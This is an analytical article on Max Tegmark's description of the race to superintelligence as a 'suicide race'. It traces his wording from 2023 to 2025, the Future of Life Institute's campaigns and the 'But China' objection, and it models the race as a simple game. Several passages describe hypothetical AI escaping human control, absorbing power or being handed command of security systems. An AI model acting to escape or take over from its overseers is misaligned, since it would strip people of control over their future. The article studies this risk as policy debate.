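# The claim that the race to superintelligence is a "suicide race"

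## Background on the race to superintelligence and the Future of Life Institute

A "suicide race" is a race in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has used the term since April 2023 for the contest to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. FLI is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Politicians and executives usually call the contest an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls it a suicide race instead because he thinks it has no such winner.

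### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Definitions vary slightly. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a TIME opinion piece, Tegmark (2023) requires only "most intellectual tasks" but specifies that these include AI development. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human level at essentially all cognitive tasks. It would easily outperform the best human chemist, general or programmer.

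The usual argument that the first might lead quickly to the second comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote this line without the condition, as organism.earth does in its collection of quotes from Good, though Tegmark includes it.

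Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. Tegmark's use of the argument differs slightly from Good's. Tegmark glosses Good's machine as "what we now call AGI", but a machine far better than any human is closer to superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion therefore starts with a designer already well above human level, while Tegmark needs it to start with one that is only about as good as people. To explain how it could, Tegmark relies on speed. He expects each round of improvement to shrink from years to weeks or hours as humans drop out of the development loop.

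Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match what people want, and keeping them that way. This is hard because an instruction can leave out most of what the person giving it cares about. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives the example of a system told to maximise a company's profits, which might use drastic methods that nobody foresaw.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that act against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It says that misalignment makes loss of control more likely, and that expert opinion on the likelihood varies greatly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both cases where AI systems actively undermine human control and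 cases where people passively cede it.

### Who is racing, and for what

The best-known American companies building these systems are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek. Many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, as FLI pointed out in the preamble to its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The rewards for the winner are roughly the same as in any new industry. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an article for FLI, listed them as money, prestige and market power. She also quoted Elon Musk as saying that if a company doesn't race but its competitor does, "they will crush you."

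Politicians describe the race as one between countries, above all the United States and China. The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and promised that winning would bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The government's *AI Action Plan* website says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Axios (2025) described the plan as focused on beating China and letting American industry move as fast as it likes.

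None of those benefits requires a superintelligence. The race for the largest ecosystem has no set end, and a country can lead it one year and trail the next, whereas Tegmark's race ends when somebody builds superintelligence. People arguing about "the AI race" may therefore mean different contests, and the word "suicide" was meant only for the race to superintelligence.

Even the first contest is less simple than the speeches suggest. Industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities are pushing Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) traces the present talk of an arms race to January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong language model and the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after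 the Soviet satellite of 1957. By November 2026, as Presidents Trump and Xi prepared to continue their dialogue on AI at a summit in Shenzhen, the White House had started calling all AI "superintelligence", a much wider sense of the word than Tegmark's.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of five founding members, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, reported in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Tegmark was president for most of FLI's first decade. The institute's *Our people* now lists him as founder and chair, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive. FLI has also campaigned on nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons,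 but AI has been central from early on. In January 2015 it brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico, and the same year it started a grant programme for AI safety research.

A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced the Future of Life Institute's 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The fifth, titled "Race Avoidance", is that teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This is a mild request, since it assumes that development will continue.

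The list uses the words "arms race" only in principle 18, about lethal autonomous weapons. Superintelligence comes last, in principle 23, which requires that it benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". That wording addresses, at least in part, the worry that a winner would keep the gains, as in an ordinary arms race. Conn's article on the fifth principle raises a similar concern. The psychologist Joshua Greene told her that the only reason to race ahead at the expense of safety is a belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to oneself. On his account, the racer gains privately and spreads the risk over everyone else. The philosopher Susan Schneider warned in the same article that a superintelligence produced by such a race could threaten humanity's existence, which is closer to the idea of a suicide race, where even the winner gains nothing.

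### The pause letter and the "But China" objection

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) became widely known in late March 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), it called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control, and it asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. FLI wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on "all key actors", and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly.

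FLI's staff drafted the text in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. More than 31,000 people have signed it. A TIME profile of Tegmark named among the signatories the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and Musk, who advises the institute.

The letter describes a race among companies and does not mention China, but its critics did. Within days, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*. The investor Bill Ackman argued that a pause would give "bad guys" time to catch up, a remark used as a headline within Fox Business' *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'*. The venture capitalist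 Vinod Khosla feared that China would overtake the United States. Fortune (2023) also quoted him as saying that he "80%" suspected Musk of wanting the slowdown to catch up.

This is the "But China" objection, that the United States cannot slow down because China would then win. It depends on China being unwilling to stop when America stops, and on the side that continues gaining something worth having. It does not depend on AI being safe. In the same interview, Schmidt said that "things could be worse than people are saying" and worried about companies rushing out products in "a race to the bottom". He preferred that the industry agree on guardrails while work continued.

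By 31 March 2023, FLI had responded to the objection that a pause would let rivals such as China catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) replied first that nobody "wins" by developing extremely powerful and potentially uncontrollable systems, and then that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. The second reply was easier to defend, but it no longer applied once the Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) called for a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years, which could give rivals time to catch up. From then on, FLI could meet the objection only by getting China to stop as well or by showing that finishing first is worth nothing. Tegmark had already made the second argument in TIME on 25 April 2023, where he reported that "But China!" was the objection he heard most loudly and answered that the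 race was a "suicide race".

### Two frames for one contest

Scholars of communication would call "arms race" and "suicide race" rival frames. In *Framing* (1993), the political scientist Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. His example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters picked out civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression as atheistic, and endorsed American support for the other side as the remedy.

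Framing can greatly change people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 percent preferred it when it was described as leaving 400 people dead.

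The White House presents the "arms race" as the problem of a rival who may get ahead, through its own ambition and because of anything at home that slows industry down. On this view, an American lead is good for the world and a Chinese one is dangerous, so the remedy is to speed up. The term can also support a different remedy. TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) explains that in a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gains on the other, yet whoever stops loses. People who see an arms race as this kind of trap tend to ask for arms control. Tegmark listed "Don't start an arms race" among the precautions that the AI industry had ignored.

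People who call the race to superintelligence a "suicide race" think the problem is anyone building superintelligence at all. They blame the competition itself, which they say keeps even frightened executives from slowing down ("No player can pause alone," Tegmark wrote). They object to racing by any country and see no merit in being ahead. Their remedy is for everyone to stop before superintelligence is built.

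Entman stresses that frames also work by leaving things out. The arms race frame omits the possibility that the machine ends up in charge, while the suicide race frame omits whatever a country might gain from AI that falls short of superintelligence. The suicide race frame also gives little attention to the chance that a careful winner gets alignment right, although Tegmark grants in the same article that an aligned superintelligence could have a huge upside.

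Unlike the two descriptions in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, which were equivalent, "arms race" and "suicide race" imply different outcomes for the side that builds superintelligence first, so one of them can be false.

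## What Tegmark and the institute said, and where, from 2023 to 2025

Whether "suicide race" is a false description depends on what Tegmark meant by it, and his wording varied. Between April 2023 and December 2024 he used the phrase on a podcast, in TIME, on a conference stage and in a reply to a report for Congress. He sometimes described a race to superintelligence and sometimes a race to AGI, and in TIME he qualified the phrase with "probably".

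### Spring and summer 2023

The Lex Fridman Podcast released an interview with Tegmark on 13 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter. Tegmark and Fridman discussed the letter at length, and Tegmark said that the pause would give society time to put the right incentives in place.

Tegmark did not blame the people who run the laboratories, whom he thought were idealists caught in a race to the bottom. He called the trap "Moloch", after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for whatever sets people against each other until all of them are worse off. Video Highlight, a site with automatic summaries of podcasts, lists some of his everyday examples, including overfishing, where each crew has a reason to catch more than the sea can replace, and beauty filters, which influencers use because other influencers do. An AI executive who wants to slow down faces the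 same problem, since shareholders can replace anyone who tries it alone. Tegmark hoped the letter would put pressure on every company at once and so give those who already wanted to stop a justification for doing so.

The phrase "suicide race" came up when he discussed China. He argued that Beijing also fears losing control of dangerous technology, citing its jailing of a scientist over experiments on human reproduction that it thought too risky. In Video Highlight's paraphrase, he then said that if anyone loses control over their AI, it becomes a suicide race that everyone loses, and that whoever gets there first won't necessarily win. Summify, a similar site, also uses the phrase and explains it as a race that no one wins. Neither site gives his exact words. If Video Highlight has his reasoning in the right order, this early version of the claim was only that everyone loses if somebody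 loses control, which leaves open how likely that loss of control is.

Twelve days later Tegmark used the phrase in print, in a TIME article built around the film *Don't Look Up*. In the film, scientists have a workable plan for deflecting an asteroid but cannot get people to care. Tegmark recast thirteen excuses for ignoring superintelligence as excuses for ignoring the asteroid. Under the ninth, "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", he answered the "But China" objection, mocking the idea that losing control to Chinese minds would be scarier than losing it to alien digital ones. He wrote that people talk as if "us" or "them" would win the race to superintelligence, "when it's probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'"

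The article gives the subject only one sentence, near the end of a long list. Tegmark needed a second image there because the film is about an asteroid, which people don't build or race to build first, so it didn't address readers who worried mainly about a rival.

Tegmark's "probably" is a stronger claim than the statistic he relies on in the article can support. It comes from a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, which is alarming but does not make a fatal result probable. He most likely bases the word on his own judgment, stated a few paragraphs earlier, that researchers have no trustworthy plan for alignment and that AI's power is growing faster than their knowledge of how to align it.

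Tegmark also wrote in the article that the pause was meant to let human wisdom about managing AI get ahead of AI's growing power. He had told Fridman much the same, calling it a "wisdom race". He wants people to run this race, in which China and America are on the same side against the technology.

By the start of June 2023, interviewers associated the phrase "suicide race" with Tegmark. On 1 June the American news programme Democracy Now! broadcast a discussion with him, transcribed as *Artificial Intelligence "Godfathers" Call for Regulation*. Two days earlier, hundreds of experts and executives had signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. One of the hosts, Nermeen Shaikh, cited a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that found China was producing more AI research papers than the United States. She then reminded Tegmark that he had called the contest a suicide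 race, and asked how Chinese regulation compared with Western regulation.

Tegmark replied that most policymakers had until then seen AI only as a source of great power, so everybody wanted to get it first. Now they were hearing that it "could easily end up with everybody just losing", and that "the big winners are the machines that are left over after we're all extinct". He thought this was good for diplomacy, because the Chinese government doesn't want to lose control over its society any more than Western governments do, and so nobody has to persuade it to take precautions. He said it had already put tougher restrictions on its own technology companies than America had.

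His opponent in that discussion was Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by algorithms. She complained that mostly white men in the technology industry were now talking about "futuristic" risks after ignoring the women who had warned for years about present ones, and she mentioned false arrests in Detroit that followed mistaken face recognition. Tegmark said he strongly supported her concerns but would not choose between addressing them and preventing extinction, any more than society should stop preventing cancer in order to prevent strokes. He did not use the suicide race argument, which is meant for people who want to build superintelligence first, and Petty was not one of them.

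In September, six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that executives had not paused because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This was only half of what he had told Fridman, because the phrase explains why sensible people keep racing when they would rather not, but not how the race ends. Eric Schmidt had used the same phrase in the spring about companies rushing out products, while opposing a pause. "Suicide race" adds a claim about the outcome that Schmidt had not endorsed.

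### Autumn 2024

Tegmark used the phrase at least five times between October and early December 2024. In 2023 he had mostly been answering people who thought a pause would help China. By late 2024 he was answering a detailed case for racing, some of whose proponents were as worried about AI as he was.

Tegmark posted *The Hopium Wars* in October on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate. The essay attacks the entente strategy, the proposal that democracies build powerful AI first and use the lead to secure their position. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just set out a version of it, and Tegmark also named the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, as a supporter. According to Tegmark, others called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China" in private. "Hopium" is slang for hope that works like a drug,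 and he used it for the hope that whoever builds AGI will be able to control it.

According to Tegmark, Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the influential *Situational Awareness*, agreed with him that machines smarter than people could take over the Earth, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". Since he saw them as already accepting the danger, he had to argue that even a careful and well-meaning winner of the race would lose. "From a game-theoretic point of view", he wrote, "this race is not an arms race but a suicide race", and he then defined both terms.

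In TIME he had written about humanity and the cosmos, but in the essay he argued that the entente strategy is "against US national security interests", whatever one's views on ethics or geopolitics. Amodei had hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. Tegmark predicted an "eternal 1984" instead, with a non-human Big Brother.

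On 11 November, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Tegmark made the argument at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him on the main stage how America should respond to the rapid development of AI, given China. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, Tegmark called the AGI race a suicide race "where whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control" to a "future machine species", and so "ruin it for everyone".

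Tegmark then predicted that it would not happen. He said China's leaders "like their power", so they would not let a Chinese company build something that took it away, and the US government would see its own companies the same way. Each government would set national safety standards for its own reasons, as it had for medicines and aeroplanes. The two would then start to worry about North Korea and push the rest of the world into a treaty against building AGI until someone had solved the control problem.

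The American half of this forecast looked wrong at first. Eight months later the White House published a plan to win the race that treated regulation mostly as an obstacle. The forecast is also slightly at odds with the phrase "suicide race". If both governments can see that the race is suicidal and neither has any reason to run it, the danger comes from companies that governments fail to restrain, and China is less of a problem than the question on stage implied. Tegmark seems to have believed this. He recommended national safety standards, which the two countries could adopt without first making a deal.

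Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, shared the stage and objected that people describe AI as either an apocalypse or a utopia. He expected it to be "a lot like the internet". Tegmark gave the opposite view to Euronews at the same conference. Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, quoted him as rejecting comparisons with the steam engine or the internet, because AGI would be "a new species". The two men disagreed about what kind of technology AI is. The suicide race claim follows only from Tegmark's view, because nobody would lose control of a country to a technology like the internet in the way he meant.

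In the same interview Tegmark said of the race between countries that "the whole framing is wrong", and that it was "just a suicide race". He asked "who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American" once everyone is extinct. He had made the same point on Democracy Now! with an American and a Canadian. But he also said there was "an arms race within the United States between different companies", and that national standards could stop it. He had published a definition a month before under which the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. If the companies are racing to AGI, theirs should be a suicide race too. He may have meant their ordinary competition for customers, or he may have been talking loosely. In either case, he used "arms race" less strictly than in the slogan.

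Tegmark (2024) made the claim most bluntly on 20 November, when he wrote in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, on FLI's website, that "An AGI race is a suicide race." He was responding to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

He reasoned that AGI would improve and copy itself very fast, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how to predict, control or reliably align such a system, he argued, and a competitive race leaves no opportunity to find out. A race also gives everyone an incentive to hand decisions over to the AI. Tegmark therefore expected that an AI nobody could control might already be running the systems that keep America secure, including nuclear ones. In this argument people give the AI some of its power in order to keep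 up, a step missing from the TIME article, where the AI has to take power itself.

Tegmark overreached when he accused the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. Fraud means deceiving people on purpose, but he also complained that the Commission's report was technically confused and seemed to have had little input from AI experts, which would be signs of ignorance.

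The Manhattan Project gave the United States a weapon that worked when Americans wanted it to and that no other country had for the next four years. The Commission's proposal makes sense if AGI is like that weapon. Tegmark took a different lesson from the same history. On Democracy Now! he had recalled the physicists who warned in the 1940s about what they were making, and said that the biologists of the 1970s, who worried about human cloning and decided against it, were a better example.

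On 2 December Tegmark made the case again in an article about Beijing's attitude to AI, Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). "We are much closer to building AGI than figuring out how to control it", he said, and this means the AGI race is a suicide race. In June 2025 he repeated the first claim almost word for word in an interview with Jan Jekielek for EpochTV, the video service of the conservative Epoch Times, and called it "the painful truth that's really beginning to sink in". Lifeboat reposted the interview. Two years earlier he had raised much the same worry on a left-wing programme.

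### The 2025 statement and the two camps

FLI launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries the later date of 27 March 2026. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

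Neither the statement nor the release contains the phrase "suicide race". Tegmark said for the launch that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" and that experts want to ban it. He seems to have taken the figure from FLI's own poll. The release does not mention China. Its criticism is that AI companies never asked anyone's permission. Anthony Aguirre, by then running FLI with Tegmark, said the companies were racing toward AI designed to replace people, which was "wildly out of step with what the public wants".

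The statement probably leaves the phrase out because of who signed it. The signatories include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Susan Rice from Barack Obama's White House, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser on AI to the Pope, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. They had to agree on two conditions for building superintelligence, but not on what would happen to a country that built it without meeting those conditions.

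Their comments suggest that they would have disagreed. Yoshua Bengio described what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he at least could imagine reaching it safely. Walter Kim, one of the evangelicals, warned against racing "without clear and morally informed parameters", which does not rule out a race that has them. Johnnie Moore, another evangelical leader, thought superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, who had helped with the pause letter, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, although the release above his comment announces a call for a prohibition. Some of these people might not have supported a text that included "suicide race", though the phrase would have suited Tegmark.

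Tegmark took a harder line under his own name. In a LessWrong post that October, he asked readers which side of the AI safety community they were on. One camp, he wrote, wants to race to superintelligence "safely". Its members believe that somebody will build it anyway, because of China or capitalism, and would rather their own company or country did. The other camp does not want to race. People from both camps had signed the 2023 extinction warning, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thought the new statement separated the two camps.

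The first camp's position is the entente strategy, extended to companies. The post shows that by 2025 Tegmark disagreed as much with other worried people as with those who dismissed the worry. But it divides people by whether they support racing, and some fit neither camp. Bengio signed the statement and wants no race, yet his comment at the launch reads as if he hopes to see a safe superintelligence one day. The division would put him in the same camp as Moore, who wants no superintelligence at all.

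Tegmark debated the same proposal with Dean Ball, who had worked on the White House's AI plan. Liron Shapira moderated the debate on his show, Doom Debates, and another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, reposted it as *Superintelligence*. The second podcast's host sided with Tegmark on the "But China" objection, rejecting the idea that basic regulation concedes the race to China. Tegmark has compared AI with medicines since at least 2023, and has wanted companies to prove a powerful system safe before they release it, as drug makers must to the Food and Drug Administration. The host disliked the thought of such a regulator for AI, and believes that patients should be free to try unproven medicines that might save their lives. He also agreed with Ball that turning a one-sentence petition into a policy that works would not be easy.

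### What changed in the wording

| Date | Where | What ends the race | Who wins | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2023 | Fridman interview, in Video Highlight's paraphrase | Someone loses control of their AI | Nobody | Conditional |
| 25 April 2023 | Tegmark in TIME | Superintelligence | "It" | "Probably" |
| 1 June 2023 | Democracy Now! | AGI | The machines left over | "Could easily" |
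| October 2024 | *The Hopium Wars* | AGI | "Machines" | "Is" |
| 11 November 2024 | Web Summit | AGI | A machine species takes control | "Is" |
| 20 November 2024 | Tegmark for FLI | AGI | Nobody named | "Is" |
| 2 December 2024 | Newsio | AGI | Nobody named | "Is" |

In TIME in 2023, Tegmark wrote that the race was probably a suicide race. By 2024 he had dropped the qualification from that sentence, but his argument still contained it. In the October 2024 essay he described the argument as being simply that AGI "will probably happen before the alignment/control problem is solved", which makes the conclusion only probable too. Readers who see the slogan without the essay don't learn this. His confidence did grow. Later in the essay he called it "overwhelmingly likely" that scaling quickly would bring AGI before anyone knew how to align or control it, and the reply to the Commission described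 the bad outcome as "almost inevitable".

The change from superintelligence to AGI matters more. Tegmark was probably following his opponents, since the Commission wanted an "AGI capability" and the companies had been promising AGI for years. But AGI would come before superintelligence, so the claim now covers a machine that is only about as good as people. To defeat the country that built it, such a machine must either be uncontrollable already or quickly improve until it is. Tegmark believes both. His definition of AGI was inconsistent, though. The essay only requires it to work "at least at human level", while the reply to the Commission is about systems "better than humans", which excludes a machine that only equals people.

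Tegmark complained to Davies that, to raise money, people "latch onto the AGI brand" and redefine it as whatever they are selling now. This is a risk for his phrase "suicide race" too, because if a company announces that it has built AGI and nothing terrible follows, people will say that someone won the race, whether or not the product was what he meant by AGI.

In 2025 the institute went back to the word "superintelligence", and it has kept using it since, as in a September 2026 statement headed "World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race". But the 2025 press release gave the word a less demanding definition. In TIME, superintelligence was "far beyond human level". In the press release, it is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, which could be true of a machine only slightly better than the best people.

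The version of the claim in which nobody wins the race and the later one in which the machine wins appeared only twelve days apart, and the TIME article contains both. In it, Tegmark named "it" as the only winner, then ended a few paragraphs later by writing that humanity is racing toward a cliff and that falling off "benefits nobody". The change from one version to the other was therefore smaller than the slogans suggest, though the table might seem to show a clear shift.

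The second version fits his reasoning better. He argued in the same article that superintelligence would most likely wipe people out as a side effect, much as people wiped out the West African black rhino because they had other uses for its habitat and horn, not because they hated it. It would be odd to say people won a race against the rhino, and a machine that removes humanity while pursuing another goal need not have wanted a victory or noticed it. "Its only winner is 'it'" is a good line because it gives readers of a race story an unwelcome answer to the question of who won.

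### Older versions, and other people's

Tegmark's argument has cold war precedents, some of which he cites himself. In the October 2024 essay he borrowed a line from the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". One reader objected in a comment that the winning move is instead to reach an agreement, which is much harder because efforts to make treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate have gone badly.

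Another reader posted a passage from Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*. A character predicts that the arms race will go on even after both sides have enough missiles to end the world. Weapons can get no worse at that point, so the race moves on to the minds that command them, and each side builds a strategic computer that must see further ahead than the other side's. The computer first demands that its owners make it bigger. Parliaments lose their say, because debating the money would give the enemy time to pull ahead. In the end the two machines play chess with people as the pawns, and the character recommends "agreement at any price". The passage contains most of Tegmark's argument, including the step where the race itself makes people hand over power, and it predates his reply to the Commission by sixty-five years.

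In a clip that Democracy Now! played before the discussion in June 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, also compared AI that might wipe everybody out to nuclear weapons. He said countries could cooperate because the danger threatened everyone, but he called stopping development "infeasible". He accepted that everyone might lose without adopting Tegmark's remedy, though in 2025 he signed the call for a prohibition.

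The closest published variant is Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, which blames competition between great powers for making AI dangerous. The article keeps the term "arms race" and claims less than its title suggests. It argues that the mere perception of such a race may push companies and governments to cut corners on safety, even though it estimates that China was one to three years behind in language models. On this account the danger comes from haste, so a racer with a long enough lead could slow down and take care, which is roughly what supporters of the entente strategy hope for.

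FLI lists Aguirre's study *Control Inversion* beside the 2025 press release, with a subtitle about superintelligent agents that "would absorb power, not grant it". Aguirre left out death, so his claim is narrower than Tegmark's. It may be more useful with governments, because a minister who does not expect human extinction can still worry about losing office. Tegmark had made the same appeal in Lisbon when he said that China's leaders like their power.

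Stuart Russell has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. In his comment on the 2025 statement, he likewise cited the developers' own view that their technology has "a significant chance" of causing human extinction. Most people who pull the trigger once in Russian roulette survive, so a company that accepted Russell's comparison could decide that the prize was worth the risk, especially as other people would bear most of it. It could not reason this way if it accepted Tegmark's description, because a suicide race has no prize.

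## The argument as a game

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defined an arms race as a contest in which "the winner ends up better off than the loser", and a suicide race as one in which "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". He appealed to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, but he gave no payoffs or calculations and didn't work out what a country should do if it expects its rival to race anyway.

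A race can be both an arms race, in Tegmark's sense, and a suicide race. Whether it is an arms race depends on how the winner fares relative to the loser, while whether it is a suicide race depends on how both fare relative to a world in which nobody finished. If a war kills a third of one country's people and two thirds of the other's, the first country has won in Tegmark's sense, but both have lost massively. A government in such a race could wish the race did not exist and still want to win it.

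### A race with two countries

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or abstain, and neither knows what the other will choose. If neither races, both get 0. A country that builds a superintelligence it can control gets +10, and its rival gets −10. If the superintelligence escapes control, both get −100. When both race, each is equally likely to win. Let p be the chance that the superintelligence escapes control whenever anyone races, and assume for now that a second racer doesn't change p.

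These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, and catastrophe is ten times worse than losing. A country that races alone wins with probability 1 − p and suffers the catastrophe with probability p, so its average payoff is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. The other average payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What happens | Average result for one country | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
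|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country races | 10 − 110p | 4.5 | −23 | −100 |
| Both race | −100p | −5 | −30 | −100 |
| Only the rival races | −10 − 90p | −14.5 | −37 | −100 |

If the rival races, racing is better than abstaining by 10(1 − p), which is positive at every p below 1. At p = 0.3, the country gets −30 by racing and −37 by abstaining. The severity of the catastrophe does not affect this difference, because the country faces the same chance of catastrophe whichever it chooses.

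If the rival abstains, racing gives 10 − 110p and abstaining gives 0. A side therefore gains by breaking a mutual halt only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Below 1/11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Above 1/11, it is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race otherwise. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

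Taken literally, Tegmark's definition of a suicide race describes the column for p = 1, where both sides get −100 if either finishes. He argued only that losing control was probable, which means some high p below 1. At p = 0.3, a lone racer averages −23 and its rival averages −37, so the race fits both of his definitions if they are applied to average results.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

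*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, analyses the same game for any payoffs. The crossing point is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe. It is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who thinks AI safety worries are mistaken but accepted them for the sake of argument. He wrote that deterrence can't stop an AGI race unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A stable mutual halt would require a chance that high only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good, which is a strange assumption to make about human extinction.

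Ash also made the better point that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but for people who fear AGI, building it and firing it are the same act. A country that has kept its promise to abstain can't retaliate if its rival secretly builds a machine that works. This is the bottom row of the table, and nothing in the post makes it less unpleasant. The crossing point doesn't depend on that row, because a country deciding whether to break a mutual halt faces a rival that is also abstaining. How bad it is to lose does affect how much a country must trust its rival before it abstains.

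The value of winning is open to dispute too. A commenter on the post pointed out that a winner might control the resources of the whole reachable universe, and that a leader who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost forever. If winning were worth +100, the crossing point would rise to 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to lower the value instead. China might start a preventive war before America built superintelligence, and an American monopoly on it could help a dictator at home. If those dangers cut the value of winning to +1, the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma at a p of just under 1%.

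### How much trust a halt needs

In an assurance game, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At p = 0.3, racing leaves it 23 points worse off if the rival would have abstained, and 7 points better off if the rival races. It should therefore race only if it thinks the probability that its rival will race is above 23/30, or about 0.77.

Suppose that a rival's victory is worth −90 instead of −10, almost as bad as the catastrophe. Racing against a racing rival then saves 35 points, and the threshold falls to 23/58, or 0.40. Two governments that agree about the machine and are both 50% sure that China will race would make opposite choices if one thought living under Chinese dominance was bad and the other thought it was nearly as bad as extinction.

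A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that this was a central disagreement between people like Amodei, who fear permanent authoritarian rule, and people who fear losing control of the machine. Tegmark replied that even someone who thought permanent tyranny much more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that China would be too. Both countries would then carry on with AI they could control, and nuclear deterrence would keep the peace. This describes the top row of the table well, but it doesn't help someone who expects to end up in the bottom row.

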